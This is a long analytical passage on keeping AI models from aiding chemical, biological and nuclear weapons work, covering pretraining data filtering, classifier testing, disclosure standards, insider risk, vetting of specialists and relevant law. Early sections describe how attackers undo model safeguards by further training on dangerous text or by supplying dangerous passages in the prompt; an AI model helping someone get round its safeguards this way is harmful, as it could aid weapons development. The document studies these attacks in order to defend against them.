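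The filtered models also held up well against tampering. Someone who downloads a model can train it further on dangerous text, and a few hundred steps of this usually undo the ordinary safeguards. These models withstood 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be collecting good training documents, which takes money and expertise.

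The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them, and did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. This is more worrying if the model has a search engine and can find the passage itself, because an attacker who already has the right paper may not need much help. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made it worse at using such passages. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

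O'Brien has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he worries about companies treating filtering, his own method, as a robust solution. He thinks it may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve.

### What honest users lose

Both teams reported that filtering did little or no harm to the models' other abilities, but neither result rules out a loss that a virologist would notice.

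O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their main tests of general knowledge because those subjects overlap so much with the dangerous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but honest users would probably lose most in these subjects. The researchers also chose to remove too much text rather than too little, and the term list alone discarded about one document in twelve from the main stage of training. In the later stage, checking the documents flagged by the list with a classifier cut the share removed from 9.4 to 5 percent, because the classifier classified nearly half of them as safe.

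Chen and colleagues found that when they made their filter stricter, performance in chemistry and biology declined first. At the setting they chose, the loss wasn't statistically significant. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with unlearning, which removed a model's knowledge of introductory virology along with the dangerous material. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

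A company that runs its own model may be able to restore some of this knowledge for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a separate library that only those users' conversations can draw on. A vaccine researcher could then get detailed help from the same model that could tell a stranger almost nothing about the subject. This takes advantage of a weakness of filtering, since a filtered model can still use dangerous material supplied in a conversation. But the company would again have a collection of dangerous documents to guard.

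Building the filter also creates harmful material. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of harmful documents, so they had a version of Claude without safeguards write some by answering WMDP questions. For one method, they also trained a model on harmful weapons text so that it would recognise similar text. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed. Those documents were already public, but gathering them in one place creates an attention hazard.

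Chen and colleagues compared several filters on artificial documents, and the best was a large model with written instructions about what to look for. But when they added it as a second check on the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Anthropic also measured the nuclear classifier's 94.8 percent on artificial examples, so its score on real conversations could be quite different.

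### What companies leave out of their reports

In May 2025 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, which covers the safeguards for its more dangerous models. According to the report, the internal version has more about company secrets, unfinished analyses and information that could help attackers. All three are understandable things to leave out, but only the last has to do with weapons, and a reader can't tell which of them explains a particular gap.

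O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but that none has explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Disclosing the percentage removed would probably not help an attacker, though a list of the removed documents might.

After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what a company should publish about its chemical and biological tests of AI models. Its 28 criteria cover how many questions a test had, who marked the answers, how often the markers agreed, whether safeguards were on, and how well people did on the same test. They also cover what result would show that a model was or wasn't dangerous, and whether anybody disagreed about the conclusion.

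Hardly any of this information would help someone make a weapon. The main exception is one sample question with the model's answer, but a company can choose a mild example. The standard was written for tests of what models know, but its questions are also useful for a classifier. Anthropic's announcement gave percentages and described the prompts only as "hundreds", so readers had to get a better count from FedScoop and work out the share of harmful prompts themselves. With two more numbers, they could have seen that the perfect score on harmless prompts proved little.

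When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Several developers already share many details of their tests with such organisations, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a follow-up that compares three companies' reports with the standard.

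A statement like this is only as good as the reviewer's access. A reviewer could write "We have seen the evidence and are satisfied" after a month with the full test set or after an afternoon with some slides. She should at least say what she saw, what she asked for and didn't get, and who paid her. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that their standard covers only how clearly a company reports a test, so a bad test could meet every criterion.

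### Sharing the filter with competitors

Anthropic hoped that the other members of the Frontier Model Forum would work with the NNSA on filters like its own. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool.

Each company that receives the agency's list of indicators is another place it could leak from. If each of ten companies had a 1 percent chance of leaking the list over some period, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The agency could reduce this risk by giving some companies less of the list than others, or by running the sensitive part of the classifier itself. But then it would need to see users' conversations, and many people would consider a nuclear weapons agency reading their chats worse than a leaked list.

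A shared classifier does little to safeguard models that anyone can download. For those models, methods for removing dangerous text before training are probably more useful to share, despite their weaknesses.

### Checking claims without seeing the evidence

Most readers will never see the nuclear indicators or the conversations that Anthropic flags, for good reasons. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes the company's September announcement that it had stopped, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons. The headline attributes the claim to Anthropic. To check it independently, a reporter would need both the users' conversations and someone who understood the biology.

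Companies' written policies don't offer much reassurance either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' safety policies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice might be better or worse. But outsiders have less reason to trust results they can't see when nobody has a duty to check them.

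The NNSA has the secret knowledge needed to vouch for the nuclear classifier, but it helped build the classifier and would be evaluating its own work. A national laboratory uninvolved in the project could write new harmful prompts, test the classifier on them in secret and publish only the number it caught. With 1,000 prompts, the detection rate would be accurate to within about one and a half percentage points. The laboratory could also include indicators that the NNSA had kept off the list, to show whether leaving them out affected detection.

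The laboratory could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts before running the test, so that nobody could change them unnoticed after a bad result. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word but doesn't reveal what the text says. An inspector with the right clearance could later use it to confirm that the prompts were the original ones.

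Testing the classifier for false alarms requires no secrecy, and Anthropic could do it without learning anything new about nuclear weapons. Questions about homework on reactors, cancer treatment and last night's news are harmless, so professors, doctors and journalists could write thousands of them and publish them all. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 such prompts, we could be reasonably confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 conversations like them. Anthropic would have to let outsiders see the classifier's results, and limit how many questions they could ask so that they couldn't find its weak points.

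## Vetting the specialists and limiting what they can take or leak

Passwords and firewalls may keep strangers away from a secret test set, but a weapons specialist has a login, a good reason to read the threat models and the training to understand them. She could misuse or leak what she can reach, a danger that security staff call insider risk. Insider risk makes up most of *q*, the extra chance of an attack that comes with employing specialists.

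### How an insider might leak

In October 2026 US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a court filing also alleges he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a new AI venture. His lawyers didn't respond to a request for comment.

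If the charges are true, he was helping an outsider on purpose. Other insiders may already have been planning to steal when they applied. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there, and that hostile states or competitors could pressure employees after they join.

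That pressure may be hard to recognise. Eric O'Neill, who used to work in FBI counterintelligence, warns that an approach rarely starts with a request for secrets and may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). A chemist might agree to advise a foreign firm on industrial safety and notice only after a year that the questions have changed.

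Some leaks are accidental. For example, a specialist in a hurry might paste part of an answer key into a chat channel that 2,000 colleagues can read. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, which worried some employees, though the company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

Specialists can also take secrets with them when they leave. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, in which US prosecutors accused two former Google engineers, and the husband of one of them, of stealing secrets about the company's phone processor. A chip design is too complicated to memorise, so a thief has to copy files and may leave a trace. A departing chemist could remember which step of a threat model matters most without copying anything.

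Using contractors exposes sensitive material to more people. Anthropic had Deloitte grade the work in its 2025 uplift trial, so people at another firm read plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Suppliers' computer systems can also expose a company's data. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), testers probing an outside system that Anthropic used reached meeting notes and salary data within 12 hours.

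### How governments screen people

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see secrets. Investigators look into her criminal record, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and officials then weigh the findings, including how long ago the events happened. Even with a clearance, she may see only the secrets her work requires.

The US Energy Department has stricter requirements for people who can reach nuclear explosives or weapons-grade material. Its Human Reliability Program requires them to get a clearance first and then take random drug and alcohol tests. Supervisors, medical staff and security officials also review every year whether each person is still fit for the job, because someone who was trustworthy when first cleared may later start drinking heavily, for example.

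People who work with dangerous germs and toxins have gone through a lighter check, which the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) described in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The FBI took an applicant's fingerprints and searched its databases for anything on a fixed list, such as a serious crime, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution or ties to terrorism. Approval lasted five years, although the FBI had begun rechecking names about every six months.

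The board explained that the nuclear model suits biology poorly because a guard can count pieces of plutonium, but a thief can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a sample too small for anyone to notice it was gone. Knowledge is even harder to track, because copying a threat model leaves the original in place and no company can list everything its chemist remembers. An AI company therefore has to rely more on judging people than a nuclear laboratory does, and it is far from clear that anyone can judge them well.

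### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, acting alone. He had worked since 1980 at Fort Detrick, the Army's main biodefence laboratory, and died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to indict him.

A court-ordered panel, mostly psychiatrists, later examined how Ivins had kept his job. CBS News' *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press story, reports its findings. Ivins had a long history of mental illness and left it off his annual medical forms. But he had named one of his psychiatrists on disclosure forms and signed several waivers of his medical privacy, and the investigators never interviewed her or looked at her records. In his last months at the laboratory, many of his colleagues saw his condition getting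 worse and didn't report it.

The panel concluded that Bruce Ivins's history should have kept him away from dangerous germs altogether (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). A competent background check might have saved five lives.

The panel, however, already knew whose file it was reading, and many people with a troubled psychiatric history never hurt anybody. Ivins's guilt is also uncertain, because the evidence against him never went to trial. The FBI compared the spores in the letters with 947 laboratory samples. Eight had all four of the mutations it was looking for, and all eight reportedly came from a flask in Ivins's care, according to CIDRAP's *NRC*.

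The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) says the Justice Department overstated the link between the spores and that flask. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, and the investigators hadn't explored this possibility rigorously. Even if the spores descended from that flask, somebody had grown them at least once more elsewhere. The review concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from, and it took no view on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied that it had always relied on the whole investigation, not just the science.

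The Army dates Ivins's clearance to September 2004, three years after the letters. The checks he had passed by 2001 may therefore have been weaker than the common description of him as a scientist with a clearance suggests.

The case is useful to an AI company even if the FBI was wrong about who sent the letters. The laboratory let a man in serious trouble keep handling anthrax. It had his waivers but didn't use them, and the people who saw him every day said nothing.

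### What screening can detect

After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered much stricter screening for everyone who worked with dangerous germs. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) examined the idea. The main obstacle, which classifiers also face, was that most alarms are false because real attackers are so rare.

The committee borrowed an example from an earlier study of the polygraph, or lie detector. Suppose a government tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, with a polygraph that is more accurate than most people expect. The examiners can set it to flag more people or fewer.

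| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | About 40 | About 5% |

At the sensitive setting, 16 percent of loyal employees fail. If the AI industry employed 200 weapons specialists and one was a spy, it would have to suspect about 32 honest people to have a good chance of catching the spy. At the strict setting, it would suspect only about one honest person, but the spy would probably pass.

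Psychological tests have the same weakness, and nobody knows what they should test for. Research on terrorists has mostly found that they are no more likely to be mentally ill than anyone else. The committee saw no "silver bullet" and warned that an employer who trusts a test may neglect physical security, such as locking cupboards.

Two years later, the psychiatrists drew a conflicting lesson from Ivins. They thought his history should have disqualified him, while the committee doubted that such a history predicts much. Both can be right, since a history that is alarming in one person's file may still be a poor way to screen 10,000 people. An investigator could have called Ivins's psychiatrist and asked about him in particular.

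The government refused 192 of the 31,349 applications it received for the pathogen check, or about 0.6 percent. The low rate could mean that laboratories had already weeded out unsuitable people, or that the check missed them. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. At the time, an appeal could only correct errors of fact, so at least one refusal in nine rested on a factual error. The committee wanted appeals to consider the circumstances as well, such as whether an offence was decades old.

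The committee was more hopeful about watching for warning signs after hiring. Insiders who do harm seldom act on impulse. Most move gradually from an idea to a plan and let something slip along the way, which colleagues can learn to notice. The NSABB reached a similar view. It opposed a compulsory national reliability programme and put more trust in managers who know their staff.

Warning signs produce false alarms, just as polygraphs do, because researchers find them by looking back from a crime and don't study the thousands of people who were angry, broke or drinking that year and never did anything. But a false alarm from a colleague may lead only to an awkward conversation, while a failed polygraph can end a career.

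American airline pilots have a system that makes those conversations easier. A pilot who is worried about a colleague can go to a committee of trained union volunteers. The committee keeps no written records, doesn't report to management, and can refer the colleague to a mental health professional. Weapons specialists could use a similar system, but it would need an exception for evidence of theft.

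### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic is advertising for a chemical weapons manager, who will write down how to make a chemical weapon. The advertisement mentions neither a clearance nor any special screening, and it offers help with visas. OpenAI asks more, at least in public, of the person who investigates leaks. Huxiu reports that it wants its next senior security investigator to have a US government clearance.

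A job advertisement is weak evidence about vetting, since many employers run their checks after making an offer. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. OpenAI tightened its vetting in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It has also installed fingerprint scanners, according to Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, and it walls off parts of its offices.

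These statements leave out most of what an outsider would want to know, including how many years a background check goes back, whether weapons specialists get a stricter one, whether anyone repeats it, who reads the access logs, and whether contractors go through the same process. Publishing these details wouldn't help a thief much. The companies' safety frameworks aren't a good substitute. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell when a company has broken a promise.

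Anthropic has been more specific about protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 it announced that two people must approve access to the weights and that it limits how much data can leave the systems holding them. Its policy at the time covered basic insider threats but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state.

Limits like these protect a specialist's work much less well than they protect model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and copying it would probably set off an alarm. A fifty-page threat model is about 150 kilobytes of text, several million times smaller, and an employee could photograph it with a phone during a lunch break.

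For documents this small, who can open them matters more. A company could keep the threat model in sections, so that the engineer who builds the filter for one step sees only the section on that step. It could log each time someone opens a section and have someone outside the team review the log. It could also require a second person's approval before anyone uses a model with its safeguards off.

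Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* lists a general lack of support for the two-person rule among the themes of a 2009 meeting where the government consulted biologists. The rule should be less of a burden at an AI company, where the second person can approve a request from her desk without putting on a protective suit. But if she gets fifty requests a day, she will soon approve them without reading them.

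OpenAI has recently taken the opposite approach, keeping most of its code in one shared collection. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work, including its model weights, is in separate collections with strict controls. The size of the shared collection may once have discouraged snooping, but an AI agent can now search it. The engineer with the alleged recording device is also said to have used a company AI tool for his research, so a company has to restrict both the folders each employee can open and what its internal AI assistants will retrieve for that employee.

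In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on outside security assessments that rated OpenAI and Anthropic on a five-level scale from RAND. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says both companies fell below level three, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them "at or just below" it. RAND designed level three to withstand criminal gangs and insiders, so even the more favorable account leaves little margin against a disloyal employee.

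### Hiring former spies

AI companies have started to recruit people who used to do counterintelligence for governments. Ma reports, using figures compiled by Reuters, that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026, up from 14 the year before and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Some of the recruits track foreign hackers, while others, in what Anthropic calls "internal risk" roles, watch the company's own staff.

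AI companies need help from former intelligence officers because an engineer who has never met a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to recognise one, while a former officer may have done such recruiting herself. But protection may not be the only motive for hiring them. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the hiring to contracts with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which look more attractive to AI companies as their share prices come under threat. The government also offers the companies some protection, but *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that some executives consider the arrangement one-sided.

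Security staff can do little if the problem is their boss. Huxiu reports that they usually have no veto and that about 90 percent of companies ignore the possibility of a compromised executive. Weapons specialists would normally pass their most sensitive findings to executives, so a company that vets only the specialists fails to vet some of the people who read those findings.

### What the checks cost

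Foreigners easily come under suspicion. Two days after the OpenAI arrest became public, the conservative site Hot Air published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a title that casts suspicion on a whole group because of one man. The pathogen rules go further and exclude citizens of countries that support terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

Some evidence supports the worry about foreign ties. The National Research Council's committee cited a study of about 170 Americans who had spied since 1947. Among those caught since 1990, 35 percent were naturalised citizens and 58 percent had relatives or close friends abroad. But these percentages come from very few cases; in one of the comparisons, 7 percent was a single person. They also don't show what share of people with foreign relatives are spies.

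A nationality rule would have had mixed results in the cases above. It wouldn't have stopped Ivins, who was American, or the OpenAI engineer, because Saudi Arabia isn't on the US list of countries that support terrorism. It might have excluded the people charged over Google's processor, who are Iranian. But it would also exclude an Iranian chemist who left because she hated the regime and who knows a good deal about what its victims suffered. An employer would do better to ask whether anyone could threaten this particular person, for example through parents who still live within reach of a security service, and how the company could help if that happened. Export rules also bar foreigners from some jobs, which is a separate matter from trust.

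Strict vetting also intrudes on people's private lives. Security officers quoted by Huxiu recommend looking into candidates' finances and social lives and perhaps giving them a polygraph. US law stops most private companies from using polygraphs to choose staff, and the figures above suggest that the tests would be of little use to them anyway. Financial checks are more reasonable but need interpreting, because a young scientist's heavy debts usually come from university. The committee thought sudden unexplained wealth was a better warning sign than debt.

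Every additional check also shrinks a small pool of candidates. There may be only a few dozen people who know a particular class of chemical weapon and want the job, so a company that rejects a good one by mistake may not find another. The NSABB feared that the most talented young biologists, who have plenty of options, would choose a field with less paperwork. It also thought that heavy security could cut researchers off from their colleagues and so make an insider attack more likely. A specialist who can't discuss her work with friends and whose employer openly distrusts her has fewer people around who would notice if something went wrong.

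Together, these points favour a moderate background check at hiring, a fair appeal, and tight limits on what any one person can open. Those limits reduce the damage from every kind of insider, including careless ones no background check would find, and they don't require the company to guess who is loyal.

### Speaking up about a danger

Secrecy rules that prevent theft can also keep an honest employee from reporting a problem. Suppose a chemist finds that a new model explains a dangerous step unusually well, and her managers release it anyway. She can't give the transcript to a newspaper, because it contains the dangerous information. If she describes the problem only vaguely, the company can say she is mistaken, and nobody outside the company can tell who is right.

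AI companies have misused confidentiality before. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork allowed it to cancel the shares of people who refused. After press reports, it dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop requiring such promises, let employees contact the board and regulators anonymously, and not punish people who go public if other channels have failed.

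Raising concerns inside the company may not be enough. OpenAI employees warned its leaders and board about weak security for years, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, according to AsiaOne. The company says it invests heavily in security, and in August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers onto the problem. That was more than three years after the first warnings, which came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

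The former intelligence officers' job is to find people who pass on company information, and a whistleblower can be hard to tell from a leaker. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation. Nothing suggests that they were whistleblowers, but a specialist who hears about the dismissals may well keep quiet about safety concerns. A company should therefore keep safety complaints away from the team that investigates leaks.

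California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives weapons specialists some protection for whistleblowing. It forbids AI developers to punish employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Assessing such risks is close to what a weapons specialist is hired to do, though contractors may not be covered. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, but anonymity offers little protection if the company has only two chemists.

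A good contract would also name an office outside the company where she may take the full evidence without permission. Its staff would have clearances and understand the chemistry. The contract would protect her if she was honestly mistaken, give the company a deadline to answer her, perhaps thirty days, and settle in advance what she may tell the public if the answer is inadequate. She could say, for example, that she reported a severe chemical risk in March and the company released the model in April, without revealing anything about the chemistry.

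### What specialists are owed

The company should plan for a specialist's departure when it hires her. On her last day it has to close her accounts, recover any documents and record which material she had seen, so that it knows where to look if something leaks. She should remain bound not to reveal dangerous details, but she should be free to talk about the company's conduct. If the company wants to keep her from joining a competitor for six months, it should pay her for those months. It should also tell her in writing what she may discuss with a new employer, because her career probably depends on knowledge the company wants kept secret.

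How a specialist leaves a company affects security as well as fairness. The National Research Council's committee worried that applicants who felt mistreated by a screening process would hold a grudge and remain in the same small research community. An expert marched out of the building by security guards after an unexplained accusation has more reason to hold a grudge than those applicants do.

Specialists may also need physical protection. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a man opposed to AI allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. US authorities have also charged a Russian with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. A weapons specialist could become a target for people who hate her employer and for people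 who want what she knows. Anthropic's precise job titles make such specialists easy to find, so they should be free to use vaguer ones in public.

A specialist also needs to be able to ask for help without losing her job. Some specialists read disturbing conversations all day, and others spend months imagining mass murder in practical detail. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* explains that workers at Fort Detrick could lose access to the laboratory for seeing a doctor outside the Army or taking prescription medicine, and that anyone who sought treatment privately could easily hide it. This rule gives people in trouble a reason to avoid treatment or conceal it. An AI company would do better to pay for confidential counselling, and to move someone who is struggling to less sensitive work for a while at the same salary.

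## What law and professional codes require

Many older laws apply to what weapons specialists know and whom they may tell, with the strictest rules for nuclear physicists. Legislators have recently added rules for AI models themselves. When Stephanie Hare criticised Anthropic's chemical weapons job, she told the BBC that no international treaty or other regulation covered this type of work. She was right that no government had written rules specifically for weapons specialists at AI companies.

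### Secret from the start

In 1946 the US Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which today covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel, apart from anything the government has released. Most government secrets are ordinary information until an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. It is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even if the government doesn't own it. Access requires a clearance, so a physicist without one who worked out a secret on her own would, strictly speaking, have no right to read her own notes.

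An early draft of the law would have restricted only technical information related to basic science, leaving the science itself unrestricted. Congress found the two too hard to separate, so it controlled almost everything. Later declassification made most reactor physics public, but Anthropic's nuclear classifier still has to make a similar distinction.

Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, and in 1979 the government did so. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. His information was publicly available, but the government argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore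 disclosed in conjunction with one another".

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. The magazine appealed. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

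### Could a model be a secret?

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson apply the case to language models. A model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might be communicating Restricted Data. They think its developer would probably be liable even if the model had pieced the answer together from public sources, as Morland did.

They suggest that if a company runs a model on its own computers and filters its answers, perhaps only the dangerous answers would count as Restricted Data. If people can download a model and extract the information, the weights themselves might count as Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. The developer might not know this until after release, when it could no longer take the model back.

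The law also requires either an intention to injure the United States or a reason to believe that the information will be used to do so. Judge Warren largely assumed that this requirement was met once the government had shown that the article could do harm. Zhang and Henderson point out that AI companies have made the requirement easier to establish by warning publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear risks.

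A company that hires a nuclear physicist and publishes her concerns leaves stronger evidence against itself than one that never investigated, which gives companies an incentive not to look for risks. Governments could correct this incentive by promising not to use a company's own safety findings against it if it reports them promptly.

There are serious objections to applying the law this way. American courts are very reluctant to stop publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought the bomb article was different because it wasn't history and a specific statute covered it, but another court might well disagree. It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's answer is. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.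 Somebody who publishes a model's weights may have a better claim to protection, since appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, though people can't read weights the way they can read code.

A more practical objection is that people could do this kind of synthesis long before AI. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Nobody built the bomb, so we don't know that it would have worked. But if a student can do this from public sources, suppressing one more source may not protect much.

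The objection to punishment is strongest when a model repeats what any library holds, and weaker when it saves millions of people the months of work that Morland and Phillips put in. Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is the right tool once the average person has a model that can reconstruct such secrets. They suggest concentrating on later steps, which for a nuclear weapon would include guarding uranium and plutonium.

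This reading of the law is plausible, but it rests largely on one trial judge's preliminary ruling in a case involving a magazine. A careful company would still want to know what information about warheads its model can produce before it publishes the weights.

### What a former insider may say

A specialist who once held a clearance faces a more immediate legal risk. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a separate offence for current and former government employees and contractors to knowingly give Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to have it. Prosecutors don't have to show that she intended or had reason to expect harm to the country. The penalty for this offence is only a fine, but she will also have signed a secrecy agreement that outlasts the job, and she can be imprisoned under other secrecy laws.

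Suppose a weapons specialist is grading a model's ten answers to a question about weapon design, and one happens to contain a secret she learned at a national laboratory. Marking it right would confirm the secret to every engineer who reads the marks, and marking it wrong would falsify the test. If she marks the other nine and skips that one, the engineers can infer which answer contains the secret.

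She therefore has to decide, before she sees any answers, which questions she won't mark, and send everything on those subjects to someone with the right clearance. The Energy Department similarly tells people with clearances not to comment on whether a claim published in the press is accurate or classified.

Sticking to published sources helps less than a weapons specialist might expect, because Restricted Data stays classified even after someone publishes it. Despite its name, "Formerly Restricted Data" is also still classified, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* explains, and it has included some of the most sensitive design information. A list of references is therefore not enough to meet Google DeepMind's request for tests that are demonstrably unclassified. The safest way to meet it is to have a government classification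 officer review the questions, but a company about to release a model may not want to wait for that review.

The US government has tried to deal with this by bringing companies' models into government facilities, where officials can test them with classified information. In 2024 the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the National Nuclear Security Administration to develop tests that could use Restricted Data, along with the legal arrangements for moving the models. However, a company's own physicist may never learn the results.

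### Exports across a desk

Chemists and biologists have no equivalent of Restricted Data, although the government may have classified some of what they learned in its service. They are more likely to accidentally violate export controls than secrecy laws. U.S. export controls cover know-how as well as goods. The Commerce Department's list covers items with civilian uses, such as many chemicals, germs and pieces of laboratory equipment, and the technology for making them. The State Department's list covers military items, including nerve agents, and the Energy Department has its own rules for nuclear technology.

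Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the building. If a chemist in San Francisco shows it to a French colleague on a work visa, she has exported it to France. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and a conversation or a look at her screen is enough if it reveals the technology. Whether she needs a licence depends on what she showed and where her colleague is from. The Commerce Department looks at the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department also counts earlier citizenships. If the colleague was born in Iran and later became French, the State Department might therefore treat him as Iranian too.

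These rules don't apply to colleagues who are "U.S. persons", and OpenAI limited one of its biology and chemistry jobs to this group. An Iranian with a green card counts as a U.S. person, so may be free to read a threat model that a Norwegian on a work visa can't read without a licence. US employment law generally forbids companies from going further and accepting only citizens, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

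Published information is mostly exempt from export controls. A test set drawn from textbooks should be exempt, but a threat model may include unpublished practical details that a specialist remembers from a previous job, and those can be controlled even if the rest of the document is public. Under the Commerce Department's rules, publishing unclassified technology usually frees it from control. That makes sense for science in general, but it means a company could escape some of the rules by publishing a threat model, even though publishing it would be the most dangerous choice.

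Export law also applies to what Americans do abroad. They may not knowingly help anyone in another country make chemical or biological weapons, even with information that isn't on any control list. The ban covers only knowing help, and it is hard to show that a company knew when a user hides his purpose, as the missile builders in Yemen did.

### What the weapons treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It defines these weapons mainly by purpose, so the chlorine that a waterworks uses lawfully would be a chemical weapon if somebody stored it to gas a town. A toxic chemical is lawful if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

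The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research, and protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. A defence laboratory can therefore make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification.

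A specialist who grades a model's answers is well within these limits. Her purpose is protective, and she makes no chemicals or germs. The chemical treaty's definition of a weapon covers toxic substances, munitions and certain equipment, but not documents. Her work would come closer to the ban if she passed a threat model to someone who was building a weapon, because both treaties forbid such assistance. She also couldn't make a chemical agent to test whether a model's recipe works. The chemical treaty allows members to produce the most dangerous listed agents for protective purposes only in small amounts and at government-approved facilities.

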